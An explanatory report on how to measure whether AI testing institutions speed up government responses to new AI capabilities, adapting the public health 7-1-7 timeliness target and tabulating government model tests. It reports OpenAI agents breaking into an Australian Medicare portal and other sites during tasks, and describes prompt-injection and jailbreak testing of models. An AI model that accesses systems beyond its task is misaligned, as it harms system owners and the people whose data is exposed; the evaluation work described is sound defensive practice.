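# How to tell whether AI governance institutions speed up responses to new AI capabilities

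## The claim that standing institutions save time

AI governance institutions are public bodies that track what advanced AI models can do, test them for dangerous abilities and advise governments on how to react. A few can also give orders to the companies that build the models. Britain opened the first in 2023. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, nine other governments (counting the European Union as one) joined Britain in an international network in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes.

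One reason supporters give for building AI governance institutions early is that it saves time. Hiring experts, building tests, arranging access with developers and writing legal powers take months or years. A government that has done this beforehand should therefore respond sooner when a new model turns out to have an alarming capability.

Here, governance capacity means the staff, money, tools, legal powers, access and working routines that let a government body act on AI. A capability is something an AI model can do, such as completing a simulated attack on a computer network. A response is an act by a public body, with a known date, that a new capability prompted, such as a finished test, a published finding, a warning or a binding order. The counterfactual is how long that response would have taken if the institution had not existed or had been weaker.

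### Three bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and pre-deployment access to leading models, which means that developers let it test them before the public can use them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the goodwill of developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reached the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about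 safety. So far the big developers have mostly cooperated. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute receives early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been officially renamed again, after a White House directive of 29 September that Pareesa Afreen describes in *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026). Its parent agency, NIST, sets out its mandate on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is to be industry's main point of contact for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers,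 and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. The mandate does not oblige American developers to take part.

In the United States, compulsion has come from elsewhere in the government. In June 2026 an executive order set out a "voluntary" arrangement for access to new models. Ten days later, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the government issued a directive against access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the model for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the defence think tank RUSI.

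The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) must hand over documents on request. If the documents are inadequate, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can then call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

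### How preparation could turn into speed

In an invented example, a government needs six months to hire specialists, four months to build tests, two months to agree access with a developer and one week to run the tests. If it starts from nothing and does these jobs one after another, it has a result after a year and a week. If it does the three preparatory jobs at once, it has a result after six months and a week, because hiring takes the longest. If a standing body has already done the preparation, the government needs only the week, which saves between six months and a year.

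Preparation shortens a response only if the lack of it was causing the delay. Suppose instead that the response that matters is an order to withdraw the model, that no law yet allows such an order, and that parliament needs two years to pass one. Both governments then wait two years, even though the one with the testing body has an excellent dossier on the model.

There are few real figures for these delays, but the British record gives two rough ones. The OECD's policy database shows that UK AISI took seven months to go from a taskforce in April 2023 to an institute that November, although a founding date is a poor guide to when staff could first test a model properly. Legal powers have taken far longer. Ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing in an official reply, summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation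 and Technology Committee report*. In July 2026, Narayan said only that legislation might eventually come. By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was rejecting calls for a law requiring independent tests because British rules alone could restrict access to technology from overseas, according to an interview in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Three years after the institute opened, it still has no power to demand a model.

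*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dramatic figure, stating that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. The paper includes no calculation to support this figure. The practices are also mainly those of AI companies, such as protecting software from theft, so the figure applies to governments only by analogy at best.

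### Why people who disagree about AI accept the claim

Supporters argue that standing institutions save time because AI advances faster than governments can legislate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They add that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A standing testing body looks like a way around this dilemma because it commits a government to learning about AI but not yet to a rule.

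That last step is an inference. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and supply only the premise that governments are slow and AI is fast. UK AISI staff also formed part of the report's secretariat.

Clymer and colleagues go further and describe the mechanism. They use "adaptation lag" to mean that safety and governance measures fall behind capabilities that change quickly. They argue that how well society can protect itself depends on how much time passes between a developer telling its government about a dangerous capability and malicious or careless people getting access to it. Governments need to see the danger early and be able to act on it, and acting may require new legal powers.

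Officials have made the same case for their own institutions. The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is based on the belief that governments can develop effective responses to AI only if they understand the technology better. Two years later, in the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan praised the institute for building the scientific capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

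The sceptics doubt that AI is about to become an uncontrollable superintelligence. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think regulators are badly placed to identify AI's risks before deployment, and they oppose what they call nonproliferation, which covers licences, bans on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and other limits on who may have powerful AI. Their alternative is resilience, which means "taking actions before harm occurs" so that society can limit the damage when harm does come. Their proposals include technical expertise in government and early warning systems, which they class as "no regret" policies, useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also credit many resilience measures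 with easing the "pacing problem", in which governance cannot keep up with technology.

The sceptics also want governments to prepare early, for a similar reason. In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, so they want the preparation done now. But they say resilience needs a government that can legislate, fund, coordinate agencies and spread warnings quickly, and they do not think the US federal government is known for doing these things well.

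*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) says that governments must build the capacity to track AI and react appropriately to new developments. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The two groups agree on this even though their forecasts differ widely. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

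Standing institutions can appeal to both sides of the argument about superintelligence before it is settled. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a delay of weeks could do great harm, so a government will want its testers already in place. If AI stays ordinary, the same people can help with ordinary hacking and fraud, and the state will not have banned anything in the meantime.

This agreement isn't evidence, because nobody in either camp measured a response time. The camps also overlap, since Narayanan was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Kapoor belonged to its writing group. Academic proposals have a similar lack of evidence. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) designs a framework for public institutions that is meant to hold up whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but acknowledges that the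 paper contains no original empirical test of it.

The claim that standing institutions save time could be false. An institution can prepare for the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which may work less well now that developers also improve performance by using more computing power when the model answers. Tests can become outdated in the same way. The work might also have happened without the institution, because developers test their own models, as do private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A new office can also add delay if a minister who would have decided alone now waits for its findings.

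### Existing, acting fast and acting faster

Writers on AI policy often conflate whether a standing institution exists, whether it acts fast, and whether it acts faster than the government would have without it. Only the last question tests the claim that standing institutions save time.

The CEPA article shows how easily the questions merge. Its author, Marta Granados Hernández, reports that Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, that UK AISI was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety, and that within a week the institute had published an evaluation warning of the model's hacking ability. This account shows that the institute exists and was probably quick, although Granados Hernández does not say when the week began. It is harder to say whether the institute made anything happen sooner. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back,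 so the evaluation did not cause that decision. The evaluation may have brought forward an independent public finding, but knowing by how much would require estimating when someone else would have published one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute highly effective, citing dozens of vulnerabilities found, evaluation tools that other organisations have adopted and technical talent drawn into government. These are real achievements, but none of them measures how quickly government responds. The American directive against Fable 5 was a fast response, issued three days after launch, and it did not rest on any power of CAISI's. Anyone using it as proof that testing bodies speed governments up, or that governments manage without them, would need to show what, if anything, CAISI contributed.

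To judge whether standing institutions save time, an evaluator first has to name the events that start and end the period being measured, because "within a week" can describe very different delays. The evaluator then records the dates of tests, findings, warnings and orders, along with cases that have had no response yet. The next step is to look for a comparison, such as another government that faced the same model with less capacity. Because real events arrive irregularly, scores and drills are needed to test readiness between them, and repeating them shows whether an institution is losing its abilities. Finally, the evaluator has to ask whether the speed was useful, since a quick response can still be wrong or come after the capability is freely available.

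## Choosing when the clock starts and stops

A response time is the number of days between a start event and an end event, and one case can have many of them. In an invented case, a company's engineers find on day 0 that their new model can break into a well-defended computer network. They give a government testing body access on day 40, announce the model on day 60 and release it as an open-weight model on day 90. The testing body finishes its tests on day 54, sends the results to ministers on day 57 and publishes them on day 75. The government's cybersecurity agency warns businesses on day 80, and a binding order reaches the company on day 200. Four start events and five end events give 20 response times, in days:

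| Clock starts when | Test finished | Result with ministers | Result published | Warning issued | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists in the company | 54 | 57 | 75 | 80 | 200 |
| Government gets access | 14 | 17 | 35 | 40 | 160 |
| Company announces the model | −6 | −3 | 15 | 20 | 140 |
| Company releases the weights | −36 | −33 | −15 | −10 | 110 |

A negative number means that the government acted before the start event. Depending on which events are chosen, a minister could truthfully say that the government took two weeks, and an opponent that it took 200 days. An earlier start event adds more of the company's delay to the total, and a later end event adds more of the government's.

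### Start events

Starting the clock when a capability first exists measures how long the danger went unanswered, regardless of who was to blame. This is the delay a citizen would most want to know about. But only the company that developed the capability can know that date, and even the company often doesn't know it.

Starting the clock when the government gets access measures how fast the testers work. Both dates are in the testing body's own files, and the measure is fair to the staff, who can't test a model they don't have. But it is a poor way to find out whether institutions save time, because the institution affects when the clock starts. Suppose that without the testing body, the government in the invented case would have got the model on day 60, along with everyone else, and hired consultants would have tested it in the same 14 days. Measured from access, the response time is 14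 days either way, so the testing body seems to have saved nothing. Measured from the announcement, it is −6 days with the testing body and 14 days without it, a saving of 20 days.

The announcement date is public and the same for every country, which makes it the best starting point for comparing governments. The time from announcement to publication of the results shows how long outsiders had to rely on the company's claims about what the model could do. But a company may use a model internally for months before announcing it, and this starting point leaves out that time.

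The date a model's weights are released is also public, and the release changes what the government can still do. An order to withdraw the model has to come before the release, so its number in the bottom row of the table would have to be negative. A warning is still useful afterwards. This clock can't cover every case, because many models never have their weights released.

### End events

A finished test shows that the government has technical ability, but not that anyone used the result. The date the result reached a minister or senior official shows whether the testers can get their findings to people with power. Governments rarely publish that date.

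Publication is the easiest end event for an outsider to verify, but it can mislead, because testers who find a dangerous flaw may be right to tell the company privately and publish later. A warning, such as advice to hospitals to install a security update, comes closer to protecting people because it tells them what to do. A binding order is the strongest response and usually the slowest, partly because the law requires consultation. Officials sometimes review the evidence and sensibly decide against an order, so an evaluator should count a recorded decision not to act as an end event. Otherwise the government will look as if it never responded.

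### How public health solved the problem

Public health officials faced the same choice and agreed on a standard set of dates. Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *7-1-7*, proposed in The Lancet that countries should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days, notify the authorities within 1 day and complete the early response within 7 more. The clock works like this:

1. **Emergence** is the day the outbreak began. For a disease that isn't normally present, this is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a set level.
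2. **Detection** is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system, for example when a doctor wrote down a suspected case. The target is 7 days from emergence.
3. **Notification** is the day the news first reached a public health authority responsible for acting on it. The target is 1 day from detection.
4. **Completion of the early response** is the day on which officials had taken the last of seven actions. The target is 7 days from notification.

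The seven actions are starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting treatment and infection control, starting countermeasures in the community, informing the public and setting up coordination. Several count from the day they begin. The 7-1-7 Alliance, the partnership that promotes the target, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that officials should mark an action that wasn't needed as "not applicable" rather than leave it blank, so that nobody mistakes it for a missing date.

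Frieden and colleagues chose speed as their measure because they found the existing scores inadequate. After the west African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, international bodies developed several ways to rate a country's readiness. One of them, the Joint External Evaluation, gives scores from 1 to 5 for capacities such as laboratory testing. Frieden and colleagues objected that such frameworks cover separate parts of a health system and neglect things that are harder to score, such as leadership and quick access to money. The scores had been useful but not enough to predict which countries would respond well to COVID-19. Frieden and colleagues called the speed of effective detection and response "the optimal measure of performance". They also saw a political advantage in a simple number, which makes it easier to raise money and hold governments to account.

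The numbers in the 7-1-7 target came partly from data on past outbreaks. The 7-1-7 Alliance cites a study of 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019, in which the median time was 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification. The target's developers compared those figures with the incubation periods of diseases that cause epidemics.

### What happened when countries used it

In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2023), Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct the dates of 41 public health events between 2018 and 2022. Of these events, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target. Only 11 events (27%) met all three, although the median times were close to each target, at 6 days to detect, 0 to notify and 8 to complete the response.

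The choice of end event made a large difference here too. Officials took the first response action within a day of notification in 80% of the events, but they completed all the actions within a week in fewer than half.

In Uganda, response teams collected the dates for 42 events between October 2021 and December 2022, and officials reviewed 13 of them while they were still going on. Kakooza, Lamorde and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda*, report that 52% met the detection target, 74% the notification target and 45% the response target, and that 24% met all three. These results are close to the five-country ones but don't independently confirm them, because the studies share several authors and cover overlapping periods, so some Ugandan events may appear in both.

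Thailand has a much larger record. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026), half of the 1,435 events assessed met the full target. For the diseases that Thai law classes as dangerous, officials met the notification target in 95% of events and the response target in 99%, compared with 73% and 83% for all events. The law requires officials to report these diseases within three hours and investigate within 12. These deadlines may explain the difference, but officials would probably respond quickly to a suspected case of Ebola anyway. The dangerous diseases had no such advantage in detection, which was on time in only 71% of those events, compared with 85% of all events.

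These studies show that governments can measure response times with ordinary records, but not that meeting the target saves lives. Bochner and colleagues left that question for later research and acknowledge that countries chose which events to include and that officials assessed their own work. When a date was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which can only make a response look faster than it was.

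### What a missed interval points to

Splitting the total time into intervals shows where the delay was. Officials in the five-country study listed 129 bottlenecks. The most common bottleneck in detection was health workers not suspecting the disease. In notification, it was someone knowing about the event but failing to tell the right authority, and in response, it was a lack of money or other resources. A country that is slow to detect outbreaks may need to train its nurses, while one that is slow to respond may need an emergency fund. Nigeria set up such a fund, and its median response time fell from 6 days to 2.

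Resolve to Save Lives, the health organisation that hosts the 7-1-7 Alliance, describes a measles outbreak in Uganda's Kasese district in which response teams lacked the fuel and vehicles to reach affected communities. District leaders then wrote a new procedure for releasing money quickly. In a Thai camp, officials detected a diarrhoea outbreak late because aid workers had been contacting local health staff through the wrong channel. Officials then introduced new data-sharing rules. Readiness scores can miss problems like these. In the five-country study, 40 of the 291 bottlenecks and helpful factors, including poor mobile coverage and low public trust, matched no indicator in the Joint External Evaluation.

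Even with written definitions, the start date can decide whether a country meets its targets. In May 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, spread to Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) starts the clock on 8 May, when the first confirmed patient crossed the border. Uganda detected the outbreak on 14 May, notified the authorities the same day and completed the early response on 16 May, so it met all three targets. But people in Congo were already ill before 8 May. If the clock had started two days earlier, detection would have taken 8 days instead of 6, and Uganda would have missed that target. The border crossing was still a reasonable start date for judging Uganda, because its doctors could not have found the patient before then. The AI equivalent is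 starting the clock when a government gets access to a model.

The Ugandan review also bears on whether standing institutions save time. The health ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation. The review credits emergency structures that the country had built over nearly 20 years of similar outbreaks, which is consistent with what supporters of standing institutions expect. But ministry staff wrote much of the review, and it includes no comparison with a country that lacked those structures.

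### A set of intervals for AI

The same approach divides the response to a new AI capability into a series of intervals. Someone controls each interval, and each has a likely cause of delay.

| Interval | Who mainly controls it | What a long delay suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability exists → someone records it | Developer | Weak internal testing or monitoring |
| Recorded → responsible public body knows | Developer | No duty to report, or no clear contact |
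| Public body knows → it has the model | Developer and testing body | No access agreement or legal power |
| Access → test finished | Testing body | Too few staff, or outdated tests |
| Test finished → decision-maker has result | Testing body and its parent department | Unclear reporting lines |
| Result received → decision, including a decision not to act | Ministers or senior officials | Nobody in charge, or no agreed threshold |
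| Decision → publication, warning or order | Government | Slow clearance, or missing legal powers |

There is not yet a good basis for setting targets for these intervals, because AI has nothing like the record of 296 outbreaks. The 7-1-7 Alliance recommends its targets only for infectious diseases, although it thinks measuring timeliness can help with other health events. Governments would first have to record the dates as events happen. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (2026) shows why this matters. In South Sudan, researchers could apply the framework to only nine of the 25 outbreaks from before the country adopted it. Only two of those nine had complete dates, compared with seven of nine afterwards.

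The outbreak analogy fails for the first interval because a new AI capability has no clear onset date. Investigators can date the start of an outbreak by asking people when they fell ill. A model may have been able to break into networks since its training ended, but testers may discover this only months later, when they first give it the right tools or instructions. Capabilities also tend to improve gradually, so the date on which one "exists" depends on how well the model has to perform.

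Developers could partly solve this by running a new test on saved versions of older models. If a version from March passes, the capability existed by March at the latest. If nobody has run such a test, the evaluator has to start the clock at the first recorded sign of the capability and state that the true delay was longer.

A doctor usually loses nothing by reporting a strange fever, but a developer who reports a dangerous capability may face bad publicity, a delayed launch or a government order.

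### DeepSeek-R1

The American response to DeepSeek-R1 shows how the choice of end event can change a result. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model with open weights on 20 January 2025. The announcement, the release of the weights and the government's access all happened that day, so three of the four start events have the same date. The date of the fourth, when the capability first existed inside DeepSeek, is not public.

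In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department says that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but that the results then stalled for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The public report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. If the former official is right, testing took at most 7 of those days, or about 3%, and doubling CAISI's staff could have saved a few days at best.

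The 253 days need careful interpretation because the September report went beyond the January test. It also covered DeepSeek's V3.1 and compared the Chinese models with OpenAI's GPT-5. Both came out in August 2025, so CAISI must have done part of the work in the last few weeks before publication. Counted from the release of V3.1, the report took about six weeks. NIST presents the report as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told CAISI in July 2025 to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Counted from that instruction, it took about ten weeks.

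The explanation for the delay also comes from one witness, who was arguing in the same article for a bigger CAISI budget and a clearer directive from the commerce secretary. A more ordinary explanation, the change of government, could also be true. R1 came out on the day of President Trump's inauguration, and the new commerce secretary did not take office until February. The transition might explain several weeks of delay, but it would not easily explain eight months.

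Testing and deciding need separate clocks. If the clock stops when testing ends, R1 is evidence that a standing body produced a quick result. The same case looks like a failure if the clock stops at publication, though the cause lay with officials above the testers. The former official contrasts it with the assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which the British and American governments jointly published within days in 2026. In the official's view, that assessment shows what clear direction can do. The clock for a binding response was still running in 2026, when the former official was proposing that the Commerce Department use existing powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models.

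### The Medicare portal

With R1, the delay came after the government had the facts, but in Australia in 2026 most of it came before. Incidents are easier to date than capabilities because computer logs record when they happened. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates, taken from emails a minister tabled in parliament.

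OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The two steps took 83 days, or 84 counting from 18 June, as the prime minister did. The 7-1-7 target would have allowed eight days for both.

After that, the government caused the delay. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff read it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

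More than one of these dates could count as notification. Under the public health rule, notification is the day the news reaches an authority responsible for acting. Services Australia qualifies because it owns the portal, and counting to the day it heard gives 83 days. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, could also qualify, because Services Australia asks the public to report cyberattacks to it on the web page *Report a cyber security system risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a digest of press reports, the directorate heard on 15 September, which gives 88 days. Counting to the day the AI Safety Institute knew gives 92.

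OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In many places, public health rules avoid this kind of delay by requiring doctors to report a suspected case without waiting for laboratory results. The report still counts if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

For most of this period, Australia's AI Safety Institute could not have responded faster, however well funded it was, because nobody had told it about the breach. A duty on developers to report incidents might have cut the 29 days, and an agreed contact point could have cut some of the nine. The first 54 days depended on whether anyone at OpenAI was looking for breaches. OpenAI took only a week to learn of its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). It found the June breach of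 the Medicare portal later, during a review of past activity it began after the Hugging Face incident.

Some incidents have no notification date. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. If journalists had not found the incident, it would be missing from any list of response times, and the average would look shorter.

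## Collecting the record of government model tests

Government tests of new AI models are better documented publicly than incidents are. Developers announce release dates and testing bodies publish reports online, so an outsider can count the days between them. A useful record has one row per model, with the release date, the dates the testers finished and published, the days from release to publication, and what they tested.

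The table below covers the models that CAISI published reports on in 2025 and 2026. It also includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Chinese model that CAISI had published nothing on by 5 December 2026.

| Model | Released | Test finished | Published | Days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Within a week, by one account | 30 Sep 2025 | 253 | One report on three models: capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
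| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Not public | 30 Sep 2025 | 125 | Same report |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | Not public | 30 Sep 2025 | About 40 | Same report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 36 | Capability in four fields, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 24 Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 7 | Capability in five fields, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 17 Jul 2026 | 31 | Capability, hacking, agent security, safeguards |
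| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 16 Jul 2026 | Not public | 23 Jul 2026 | 7 | Hacking only, "preliminary" |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 Aug 2026 | Not public | 17 Sep 2026 | 34 | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct 2026 | Not public | Nothing by 5 Dec 2026 | More than 43 | None published |

Most of these dates come from the agency's own pages, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* and *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Some rows are less certain. The date for R1-0528 comes from the model's name. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the month of testing and the day of publication but no release date, so the seven-day figure could be off by a day or two. The publication date for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic. The release date of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from The Next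 Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

### What the American dates show

CAISI has published five reports since November 2025. In chronological order, they came out 36, about 7, 31, 7 and 34 days after the model's release. The delays have not steadily shortened, and five cases are too few to tell whether staffing, workload or politics explains the variation. Differences in scope explain some of it at best, since the V4 Pro report covered five fields in about a week, while the GLM-5.3 report concentrated on hacking and took 34 days.

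Only the GLM-5.2 assessment has an exact finishing date. CAISI took 22 days to finish it and another 9 to publish it. For Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST says that CAISI did the evaluation in November, so at least 12 of the 36 days came after the testing. The delay after testing appears shorter in both cases than for R1, where nearly all of the 253 days came after the test if the former official is right. But both cases suggest that publishing takes a noticeable share of the time even when nothing unusual delays a report.

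These dates can't show whether CAISI saved time. CAISI existed in every case listed, so there is no case without it to compare with the 7 or 34 days. The models are also all Chinese, although CAISI tests American ones too, and the dates stop at publication.

The record also leaves out responses that didn't begin with a published test. The American directive against Fable 5 is not in the table because NIST's list of CAISI notices includes no report on the model. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

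### British and Japanese tests

UK AISI publishes tests of American models as well as Chinese ones. The days in this table again run from release to publication.

| Model | Tester | Released | Published | Days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Nov 2025 | 26 Nov 2025 | 25 at most | Whether the model behaves as intended |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | 7 Apr 2026, to selected users | By 14 Apr 2026 | 7 at most | Hacking puzzles and simulated networks |
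| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Late Apr 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | About a week | Hacking puzzles and simulated networks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | About 24 Apr 2026 | 16–21 Jul 2026 | 83 to 88 | 70 hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 16 Jun 2026 | 16–21 Jul 2026 | 30 to 35 | Same post as V4 Pro |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 14 Aug 2026 | 30 Oct 2026 | 77 | Writing attack code |

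Several of the British dates come from secondary sources. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the day Anthropic announced the model but not the day the post appeared. The post was online by 14 April, when the blogger Willison (2026) linked to a discussion of it. Digital Today, a Korean news site, dates the GPT-5.5 report to 30 April. OpenAI had launched that model the week before, according to an Ars Technica story quoted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

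UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the post on the two Chinese models, has no date either. The institute lists it between posts from 7 and 21 July. It also mentions the planned release of weights for Kimi K3, a model that came out on 16 July, so it probably appeared between 16 and 21 July. An evaluator should record a range like this instead of guessing a day.

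The Japanese date comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news story reporting that the institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

### What the testers did in seven days

The fastest report with exact dates is the joint American and British one on Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests.

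The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) from Carnegie Mellon University. It asks models to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

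The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Neither test was new. UK AISI had used The Last Ones on Mythos Preview in April, and CAISI had run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2. The seven days therefore covered setting up the model, running the tests, analysing the results and agreeing a text between two governments, but not building the tests. Preparation is supposed to save time in this way, although ExploitBench came from a university, and a government without a testing body could have used it too.

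Computing costs probably did not determine the pace of testing. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so ten attempts with either model would cost less than $1,000.

The two governments kept the test narrow partly because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, so CAISI could not download the model the way it had downloaded GLM-5.2. The joint report does not cover biology, software engineering or whether outsiders can hijack the model while it works for someone else.

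CAISI did much more in its 22 days on GLM-5.2. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model would obey them. It tried 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and asked sensitive questions about biology. It checked its own set-up by reproducing two scores that the developer, Z.ai, had published.

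DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between the two. In about a week, CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks and compared its running costs with those of an American model. CAISI reported no tests of security or safeguards. It ran only part of one hacking benchmark of 285 puzzles and estimated the full score statistically.

CAISI made that estimate using item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. The probability that model *i* succeeds at task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of success. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can place a model on the same scale as its rivals even when the model has attempted fewer tasks, though with a wider margin of error. Kimi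 K3's score had a wider margin than the others because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

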